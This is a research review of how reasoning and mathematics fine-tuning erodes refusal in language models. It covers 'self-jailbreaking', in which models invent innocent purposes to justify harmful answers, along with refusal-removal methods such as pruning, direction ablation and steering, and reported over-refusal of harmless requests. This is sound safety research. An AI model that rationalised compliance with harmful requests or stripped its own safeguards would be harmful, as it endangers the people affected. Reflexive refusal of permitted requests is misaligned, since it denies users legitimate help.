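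The models' reasoning often described a request as harmful or illegal and then added an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned, such as research or fiction. In other cases, it cited a possible benefit or a legal exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful. The s1.1 training data contained none of the common phrases in these justifications, so the models can't have copied them from there.

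Only about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers came with excuses, so excuses can't be the whole explanation. When asked directly, the reasoning models labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. Every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that models mostly keep their ability to recognize harm after benign fine-tuning.

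### Compliance and perceived harm

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach used opposing system prompts to compute two directions in the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. At the end of a harmful request, the reading along the compliance direction was strongly negative in Qwen and strongly positive in s1.1-7B, so much of the change is present before the model begins reasoning.

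They then measured how each excuse changed the two readings, using 102 examples they had checked by hand. As a control, they had the model rewrite the excusing sentence until it no longer excused the request, keeping all the earlier reasoning fixed. On average, an excuse raised the compliance reading by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed them by only −0.2 and +0.1.

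The control rules out the possibility that adding any sentence would have caused the drift. But an excuse describes the request as less harmful, so activation along a direction that tracks the content of the text would fall whether or not the model's answer depended on that direction. Steering toward perceived harmfulness after an excuse brought back refusals, which is better evidence that the answer depends on it. This evidence isn't decisive, since such steering can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

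### Repair with fifty examples

Yong and Bach next retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning problems. Each example contains a harmful request, reasoning about the request based on a usage policy, and a refusal. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and in a similar experiment with Llama it fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. The retrained Qwen model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests.

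In about 37% of its safe replies, the model still made an excuse in its reasoning but refused anyway. Its compliance reading had also fallen. These refusals, and the many earlier harmful answers that came without an excuse, suggest that the general rise in compliance matters more than the excuses.

The researchers did not report whether the repaired models over-refuse, which is worth checking. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that safety training on STAR-1, the dataset that supplied the 50 examples, raised the refusal rate of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless requests from 1.6% to 36.4%. Training on 50 examples might cause a smaller increase than training on the full set of 1,000.

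### Mathematics with and without long reasoning

Yong and Bach's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mathematics from that of the reasoning style. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, come closer. They trained three pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, once with long exploratory reasoning before each solution and once with the solution alone. Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI rose substantially in all three models after training with the reasoning, and much less after training without it. Excuses appeared in 6.3% of replies before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3% after training with it.

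Ren and colleagues suggest that the long examples teach a habit of looking for a way around obstacles, and that refusal then becomes one more obstacle. That is plausible, but the examples with reasoning were also far longer and improved the model's math much more. Training with the reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 77.8% to 95.1%, while training without it raised the score only to 82.4%. The larger loss of refusal might come from the habit, the gain in ability or the amount of text. The study also counted excuses by keyword search, which is more likely to find one in a longer reply.

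The models had not been through safety training, so any refusals they gave came from pretraining. A chat model might lose more or less of its refusal behavior. The experiment still shows that mathematics as a subject isn't the main cause, because both versions used the same problems and solutions.

### RefusalGuard

Mathematics training also weakens refusal in ordinary chat models. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and separately on ten harmful examples. They compared LoRA with their own method, RefusalGuard. The table gives harmful compliance on three sets of requests, and accuracy on GSM8K:

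| Model and training data | Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | LoRA | 42.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | RefusalGuard | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma, harmful examples | LoRA | 72.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma, harmful examples | RefusalGuard | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama, mathematics | LoRA | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 81.0% |
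| Llama, mathematics | RefusalGuard | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama, harmful examples | LoRA | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama, harmful examples | RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 67.0% |

With LoRA, compliance after mathematics training was a little over half what it was after training on the harmful examples. Asif and Amiri also trained Llama on medical questions and on general instructions. Harmful compliance was 34% to 39% after mathematics training, 33% to 38% after medical training, and 34.5% to 39.5% after training on general instructions. This is close to the comparison needed to show entanglement, and it gives no sign that mathematics is more closely tied to refusal than medicine or general instructions are.

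RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. It first finds several refusal directions in the original model, then penalizes any edit that moves an activation within the space they span:

loss = task loss + λ × ‖P(h' − h)‖²

Here h and h' are the activations before and after the edit, P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the refusal space, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the refusal space is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), an edit of (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along it, and the penalty is 0.36λ. An edit of (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to that direction and has no penalty, so the model can use it to learn mathematics.

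In a separate test on Llama, harmful compliance was 41% with λ at zero, 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5, while the score for general usefulness fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. Most of the safety benefit therefore comes from the penalty rather than the switch from weights to activations. Asif and Amiri did not try protecting a random space of the same size, which would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the refusal directions.

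The main results have two other weaknesses. RefusalGuard scored 3.7 points below LoRA on GSM8K in Gemma and 1.7 below in Llama, but without scores from before the training, it is unclear how much of the improvement was lost with RefusalGuard. The safety measures also contradict each other. After mathematics training with RefusalGuard, Gemma supposedly refused 95% of the AdvBench requests, yet 28% of its replies received a harm rating at or near the maximum. At least 23% of the replies would have to be both refusals and extremely harmful. The harm figure for LoRA was 48%, so by this measure RefusalGuard helped much less than the table suggests.

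### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The s1.1 models learned by imitating written solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that learns from its own attempts might drift less from its old behavior than one that imitates written solutions.

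*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average across Qwen2.5 models, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Much of the average decrease came from a mathematics model that had little refusal behavior to lose. Before training, it gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the largest test set, and two versions of reinforcement learning reduced this to 52.6% and 38.0%.

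Only the 32-billion-parameter chat model went through both kinds of training. The table gives its results on the largest harmful set and two mathematics tests:

| Training | Harmful compliance | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Supervised (s1.1) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

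After reinforcement learning, the model solved only one more of AIME's 30 problems, yet its harmful compliance rose by 5.8 points. With almost no gain in mathematics, this result hardly shows that reinforcement learning is safer at equal gain. Of the two supervised models, OpenThinker improved more than s1.1 on both mathematics tests, but its harmful compliance rose less than half as much, so how much refusal a model loses evidently depends on more than how much mathematics it learns.

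Reinforcement learning raised a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its compliance with the same harmful requests rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%. This result is a better argument for reinforcement learning, although the model had no safety training to lose.

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning can leave safety unchanged. Suppose each reply follows one of several paths r, with a probability g(r) of success and s(r) of being safe. If training penalizes departures from the original model with strength β, the best policy multiplies each path's old probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

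w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

change in safety = covariance of s and w / mean of w

For example, suppose two paths are equally likely, and the first is safe 90% of the time and the second 50%, for an average of 70%. If the reward gives the second path three times the weight of the first, the second path's probability rises to 75% and average safety falls to 60%. A harmful request has no correct answer for the program to reward, so all paths get equal weight and average safety should stay at 70%.

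But the proof finds the best policy for each request separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all requests. The proof therefore leaves out the spillover between requests that would produce entanglement.

Newer work doesn't settle the matter. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 41.9% with supervised training and to 31.4% with reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning led to more stereotyping. The supervised models also refused 82.7% of a set of harmless ethical questions, up from 0.5%, so reasoning training doesn't always make a model more compliant. The safety score fell from 80% to 20% in models trained on a stronger model's output, but this result doesn't compare supervised training with reinforcement learning.

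Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. UniReason, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, was among the models that gave harmful answers to at least 60% of Yong and Bach's requests. They list its starting model only as Qwen3, so it is unclear whether that model had received safety training. They count Nvidia's model as another such case, but it started from one of DeepSeek's supervised models.

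None of these comparisons shows whether one method weakens refusal more than the other for the same gain in reasoning. Matching the amount of training wouldn't be enough, because the gains could still differ. When Ren and colleagues gave both methods the same pretrained model, problems and number of updates, supervised training scored higher on all five reasoning tests. A fair test would train copies of one safety-trained chat model with each method, stop each run at the same mathematics score and then count refusals.

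### The safety tax

Restoring refusal can also damage reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which reasoning training weakened safety, and later safety training restored it at the expense of reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance R, if there is one:

tax = max(0, R before safety training − R after)

The design of safety training affects how much reasoning ability a model loses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. It also cites a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

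Yong and Bach restored refusal in s1.1-7B without a measurable loss of reasoning ability, perhaps because they mixed a few safety examples into the reasoning training instead of adding a separate safety training stage afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a loss inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with their result.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning for safety made reasoning models safer, and preserved more of their reasoning ability, than supervised training on three safety datasets. *SAVeR²* first uses supervised examples to teach the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards on requests of moderate difficulty.

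## Whether refusal can be separated from general ability inside the network

RefusalGuard protected refusal during mathematics training by penalizing changes along a few refusal directions. Such defenses assume that refusal occupies a small part of the network that other skills don't depend on. Some researchers have found weights and directions that seem to fit this description, but others have found that the most likely candidates matter for learning in general.

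### Weights that matter mainly for refusal

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributes to refusals of harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary answers. Setting the weights most important for refusal to zero ended refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it also lowered average accuracy on six tests of reading, common sense and science from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so the model had lost all of its measured ability.

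When Wei and colleagues instead spared the weights that were also important for ordinary answers, removing less than 3% of the weights ended nearly all refusals and left accuracy above 50%. They describe the loss of ability as mild, though a drop from 58% to 50% would erase about 40% of the model's lead over guessing. A variant that removed directions from the weight matrices instead of single weights worked better. In one case, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

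The edits separated refusal from the abilities that the six tests measure. However, those tests don't measure whether a model can still write well, and a reply counted as compliant as long as it contained no stock refusal phrase.

Information about whether a request is harmful is spread across much more of the network than the weights that refusal depends on. For more than half of the attention heads, a simple classifier using only that head's output could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the heads that gave the highest accuracy isolated refusal less well than removing the selected weights.

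Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, then fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples. Freezing did little to protect refusal, which suggests that other weights also matter for it. After 100 examples, compliance with harmful requests was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of the weights frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped much more when training was very short, lowering compliance from 53% to 23% after 10 examples.

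Fine-tuning may open new routes around the frozen weights. Refusal can therefore depend on a few weights in a finished model and still be vulnerable to changes elsewhere. This dependence on a few weights may come from training. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a defense that switches off a model's main safety neurons during training so that the rest of the network learns to refuse.

### Several refusal directions

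The usual refusal direction is a difference between two averages, and nothing in that calculation keeps other abilities out of it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for a more precise direction. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should end refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

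In seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, removing the usual refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the new direction. About 45% of the apparent loss from removing refusal therefore came from using an imprecise direction. The rest might reflect a real overlap between refusal and general ability, or only that TruthfulQA questions resemble requests that models refuse.

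Wollschläger and colleagues also found sets of perpendicular directions for which any mixture with non-negative weights controls refusal. They call such a set a cone. All the tested models had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals. The two results are compatible because one study counted the directions that work and the other measured the minimum number needed. Wang and Miehling also found that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough for reliable control.

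Ablating one direction leaves the reading along a direction at right angles to it unchanged at that layer, but can change that reading at a later layer, because later layers can turn one signal into the other. Suppose the activation is (2, 3), the refusal directions are r = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The result is (2, 4). Ablating r before that layer gives (0, 3), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the reading along s is 3 instead of 4.

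Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. Removing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, and the reverse, even though the two were at right angles. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, called representational independence. Directions a and b satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a)

cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

"h without b" is the activation in a run that ablates b at every layer. Removing either direction must not change how strongly the other is present throughout the network.

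They found several nearly independent refusal directions by adding this condition to their search. Removing any one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together prevented more refusals than removing the usual direction. Refusal therefore seems to depend on more than one mechanism.

However, these comparisons are all between refusal directions. To address the dispute about general ability, researchers would need to run the same test on a refusal direction and a direction for a skill such as mathematics. A small cosine between the two would not be enough, because steering toward a compliant persona suppressed refusal even though the persona and refusal directions overlapped little.

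### The circuits that steering uses

Directions that look different may still act through the same parts of the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal steering through three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between its attention and feed-forward blocks, then looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the steering effect. About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough. The remaining connections had almost no effect by themselves.

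In two of the models, steering vectors computed by three methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size carried less than 10%.

Distinct directions are therefore weak evidence of distinct mechanisms. Directions that pass the stricter independence test may be an exception, and tracing their circuits would show whether their mechanisms are distinct. Even a small circuit may not be exclusive to refusal, because the same connections could support other skills.

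### A candidate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety occupies its own subspace of the weights, as many defenses assume, in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

To build a candidate subspace, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of the chat model made from it:

alignment update = chat weights − base weights

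For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition ranks the directions of this update by size. The top k directions form the columns of a matrix U, and P = UUᵀ projects onto the space they span. After further training on some task produces an update Δ, the projection splits it into two parts:

inside = PΔ

outside = (I − P)Δ

Adding only one part of the update to the chat model shows what that part contributes. For example, if U contains only the direction (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) splits into (3, 0) inside U and (0, 4) outside it. The part inside U has 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length.

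Ponkshe and colleagues trained each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. About the same share of each resulting update lay inside the candidate safety subspace, and random subspaces of the same size contained just as much. A subspace specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

However, equal shares had different effects. The table compares the chat model, the model with half of the new update's directions, and the model with the full update. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after mathematics training, and the harm score, which runs from 1 to 5, is measured after harmful training.

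| Model | Accuracy: before | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harm score: before | Random half | Top half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
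| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |

The top half had a larger effect than the random half on both tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to these directions, so changes along them strengthen whatever the training teaches. This is plausible because the alignment update also contains what the model learned about answering requests, which both tasks use.

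The claim that the directions amplify useful and harmful training equally is doubtful. Choosing the top half of the directions instead of a random half preserved 9 to 14 percentage points more of the full gain in accuracy, and 13 to 33 points more of the full rise in harm. Some of the accuracy differences are only one point after rounding, so this is only weak evidence that the top directions are more closely tied to harm than to accuracy.

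### Filtering a mixed dataset

Ponkshe and colleagues then tested whether the candidate subspace could work as a filter. They trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay inside the subspace. A useful filter would reduce harm faster than it reduced mathematical ability.

Accuracy and harm fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harm by about the same amount. In the two models tested for side effects, MMLU scores and over-refusal hardly changed, so neither general damage nor blanket refusal explains the result. The size of the effect is hard to verify because the paper's detailed scores are labeled as the opposite projection.

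This test could fail only for the subspaces they tried, so they also compared the updates directly. Let Q and R hold the main directions of two updates, k in one and m in the other, in a space of d dimensions. The overlap and its expected value for random subspaces are

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

chance = max(k, m) / d

Overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces with 40 and 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an expected overlap of 100/4,096, or about 2.4%.

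All the pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If the alignment and harmful updates both mainly changed safety, they should have overlapped most, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more. This could partly be because the mathematics and harmful updates both started from the finished chat model and used the same training procedure, while a company produced the alignment update in a much longer process.

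By the same measure, harmful requests had no distinct region in the activations. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems. A refusal direction could still exist, because the measure compares the directions along which activations vary most. Two groups could vary in the same ways, and so overlap completely, while their averages sit far enough apart along one direction for a classifier to separate them perfectly.

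### How far the negative result reaches

The alignment update is a poor candidate for a pure safety subspace because it contains everything the model learned after pretraining. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built another candidate by training base models only on safe replies, and again found no separation. But this training taught little safety, since Llama 2 7B's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat model scored 1.74. The resulting subspace contains little of what makes a model safe, so it can't be used to test whether safety is separable in a model that refuses reliably.

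Ponkshe and colleagues' results held when they safety-trained one small model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and when they looked at single layers of another model. The results cover only linear subspaces built from weight changes or activations, in five models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers accept that steering can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that a fixed subspace encodes only safety and continues to do so as the model learns.

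How a model is trained for safety may affect whether refusal can be separated from general ability. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety updates learned with LoRA had a similarity of less than 0.1 to the main directions of the model's existing weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full-parameter training. LoRA also preserved general performance. These figures compare safety updates with the existing weights, whereas Ponkshe's comparison involves the update for a new skill.

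*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defense that depends on the kind of separation Ponkshe and colleagues did not find. The defense identifies the weight components that respond most to safety prompts, freezes them, and trains components that contribute little to the model's response. The paper reports that this preserves safety while improving learning on the new task.

Such a separation may not last. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and then curve toward them. If g is the first gradient, η the step size and H the matrix of curvatures of the training loss, the next gradient is approximately

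g₂ ≈ g − ηHg

Suppose the first training gradient is g = (1, 0) and safety is sensitive only to changes in the second number. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the Hessian H gives Hg = (1, 0.5), then the next gradient is g₂ = g − ηHg = (0.9, −0.05). The first step does not affect safety, but the second does. A defense that checks only the initial direction of training would miss the second step's effect.

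### Damage caused by the steering method

Evidence against separation can also come from the method used to test it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more often. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature that promotes refusal and held its strength at a high constant value while the model ran. For comparison, they tried a system prompt asking the model to consider safety:

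| Measure | Unmodified | Safety prompt | Refusal feature, moderate | Refusal feature, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the tests, so refusals did not cause the drop in scores. On MMLU, the steered model instead favored option C. They suggest in the paper's summary that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability.

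The lower scores seem to come mainly from forcing a feature to stay active in every context, whatever it represents. When they amplified a feature related to philosophy as a control, scores also fell, in some cases more than with the refusal feature. The steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A feature unrelated to refusal would have been a better control, though, because the philosophy feature was among those they had found active during a refusal.

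The safety prompt raised refusal without much effect on the test scores, so refusing more often does not require a loss of ability. But the prompt had a much smaller effect on refusal than the feature did.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several later methods that steer toward refusal only when a request appears harmful, or that learn to leave activations unchanged for harmless requests. These methods can preserve general ability, but this does not show that refusal is separate from it, because they avoid intervening on the harmless requests where any conflict between the two would appear.

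Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random vectors can also weaken refusal. Direct overlap with a single refusal direction is unlikely to be the cause, since a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction.

Steering a model with a vector for a recognizable trait can make it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. When Li and colleagues steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness, harmful compliance rose from 4% to 42%. Only the part of that increase beyond what random vectors cause in the same model would be evidence that self-awareness and refusal are entangled.

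An offset in the activations can also look like entanglement. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe images had high readings along Gemma 3's refusal direction. Centering the activations removed a component that the images shared, and the safe and unsafe images then separated much better.

### Subspaces built from sparse features

Sparse autoencoders might separate safety from other abilities where ordinary directions fail, because each feature can specialize. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) make this claim for the SAILS method in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. SAILS selects features that differ between safe and unsafe replies and starts LoRA safety training from their directions.

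They also offer a proof. If safety involves r directions, a difference of averages recovers only one of them. Measured by the difference between the two projections, the error is then

√(1 + r − 2) = √(r − 1)

With five directions, the error is 2 no matter how much data is available. Sparse features can make the error arbitrarily small if each one represents a single concept.

The proof assumes much of what it needs to show, including that features represent single concepts and that only safety-related concepts differ between safe and unsafe replies. It also limits the older method to one direction, although researchers have found refusal cones with up to five dimensions.

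The experiments are more persuasive. Compared with ordinary LoRA, SAILS raised the rate of safe replies in all three tested models without lowering general ability:

| Model | Safe replies: LoRA | SAILS | Ability: LoRA | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6% | 96.8% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4% | 99.6% | 35.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 99.2% | 65.2% | 67.0% |

The comparison did not include a version that starts from the same number of unrelated features, so any structured starting point might have helped. The subspace also changes during training. With an added penalty to keep Gemma 2B's activations within the subspace, the rate of safe replies fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. SAILS is evidence that a model can learn to refuse with little loss of other skills, but not that its safety stays inside the chosen subspace.

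It is easy to compare sparse features with ordinary directions unfairly. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that removing sparse features from Gemma 2 9B seemed to affect refusal more precisely than steering along an ordinary direction. But the sparse edit acted at one layer, and the ordinary one acted at all of them. When both acted at the same layer with equal strength, the ordinary direction was more precise. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 27B, sparse features kept a large advantage, but only against steering spread across all layers.

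### Disagreements about facts and definitions

The clearest conflict is between Wei's pruning study and Ponkshe's subspace study, which differ largely in what they mean by "separate." Wei and colleagues asked whether they could remove refusal from a finished model while sparing its other abilities, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether a fixed subspace could isolate safety while the model learned something new. These questions can have different answers even for the same model, and both groups tested Llama 2 7B. Wei and colleagues also failed to protect refusal by freezing weights, which agrees with Ponkshe's conclusion.

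Researchers could test whether a refusal circuit also serves other skills by disabling it and measuring those skills, with random circuits of the same size disabled as a control. They could also repeat Ponkshe's projections with several skills and training runs to find out whether the top directions affect harmful behavior more than other skills. To learn how long a protected subspace remains useful, they would have to keep training a model on harmless data and measure both refusal and the new skill throughout.

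## Whether the overlap is inherent or a product of training

When refusal weakens as a model learns something harmless, researchers often call it a trade-off between safety and capability. The phrase can refer to three different claims. The strongest is that any model that follows instructions, whatever its design, must become less reliable at refusing harmful requests as it gains other skills. A single model would refute this claim if it learned an ordinary skill and still refused harmful requests as reliably as before, without refusing more harmless ones.

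A weaker claim is that networks of the current kind tend to lose refusal. Single exceptions don't refute it, but the claim would be hard to defend if most models stopped losing refusal once developers changed ordinary choices such as the size of each training step. The weakest claim is that particular data and settings cause the loss. This claim would be wrong if models lost the same amount of refusal for the same gain in skill under very different data and settings.

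### Competing objectives

Arguments that harmlessness and helpfulness unavoidably conflict often start with an analogy. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, calls trade-offs between safety and performance "omnipresent" in engineering. For example, a controller that can withstand the worst disturbances performs less well on average. The agenda argues that making a chat model more harmless may likewise make it less helpful, but adds that researchers still know little about these trade-offs.

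Some conflict between helping harmless users and refusing harmful ones is unavoidable, because people with different purposes can send the same words. Suppose 100 people ask an identical question about a poison and 10 of them mean harm. A model that answers with probability q helps, on average, 90q harmless users and 10q harmful ones. Training can't raise one number without raising the other unless the model has more information about who is asking.

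But most of the measured losses in refusal involve plainly harmful requests, and they came from training on material such as recipes and school mathematics. A model that could perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones could refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one. In these cases, helpfulness and safety call for the same reply to each request, and they conflict only because the same weights have to produce both the answers and the refusals.

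### What the formal results prove

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, tried to state the trade-off mathematically. They analyzed two ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. One adds safety examples to the task data and minimizes

task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ is the weight given to safety. The capability gap is the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest possible one. Chen and colleagues prove that

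capability gap ≤ λ × Σ p(x) × KL(safe answers to x, task answers to x)

where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and p(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. Suppose one shared prompt makes up 10% of the safety data, the KL divergence between its two kinds of answer is 2, and λ is 0.5. The gap is then at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is empty and the gap is zero. Math problems and requests for bomb-making instructions have no prompts in common, so the theorem implies that a model could learn to handle both perfectly.

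That conclusion is too optimistic because the proof assumes that a single set of weights can give the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. It compares the trained model with this ideal one and leaves out interference between prompts through shared weights, which is what entanglement would consist of. The proof by Cho and colleagues about reinforcement learning left out the same thing. The result is also only an upper limit on the loss of capability, so it does not show that any loss must occur.

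The other method keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original chat model. If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can rise by at most Lε. A separate theorem guarantees improvement on the task, but only if ε leaves room for a large enough step. A larger L allows more damage to safety, which fits the idea that refusal is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, but again the bound doesn't imply that any damage occurs.

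Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama 2 7B base model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated this as its safety training. They then trained it on other data while varying λ. Giving Orca more weight made the model worse at the new task. The effect was smallest when the task was editing code, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's. These results are evidence of interference between ordinary datasets, but the experiments didn't measure refusal.

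### Refusal before safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, which gives some support to the claim about current networks. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests and the Gemma 7B base model to 85.4%. The remaining replies may include nonsense as well as refusals. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I cannot", the rates fell to 16.4% and 8.7%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

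Pretraining had evidently taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training mainly needed to make them start one. If refusal develops from what a model has learned about apologies, helpers and requests in ordinary text, it may share some mechanisms with other behavior from the beginning, and better fine-tuning settings wouldn't remove that overlap.

How much a model inherits from pretraining is uncertain. In OLMo-3, the base model contained only a weak precursor of the refusal direction, and most of the direction formed later. A shared origin also doesn't mean that strengthening one behavior must weaken the other, since pretraining produced both the tendency to answer and the tendency to refuse.

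### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

If pretraining supplies much of what refusal needs, safety training may change very little in the network. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning usually adds a small change, which they call a wrapper, on top of an ability that stays intact.

Researchers trained small models on artificial tasks so that they would know exactly which abilities each model had. One model learned to count how often the letter a occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer without counting b, by counting a and adding one.

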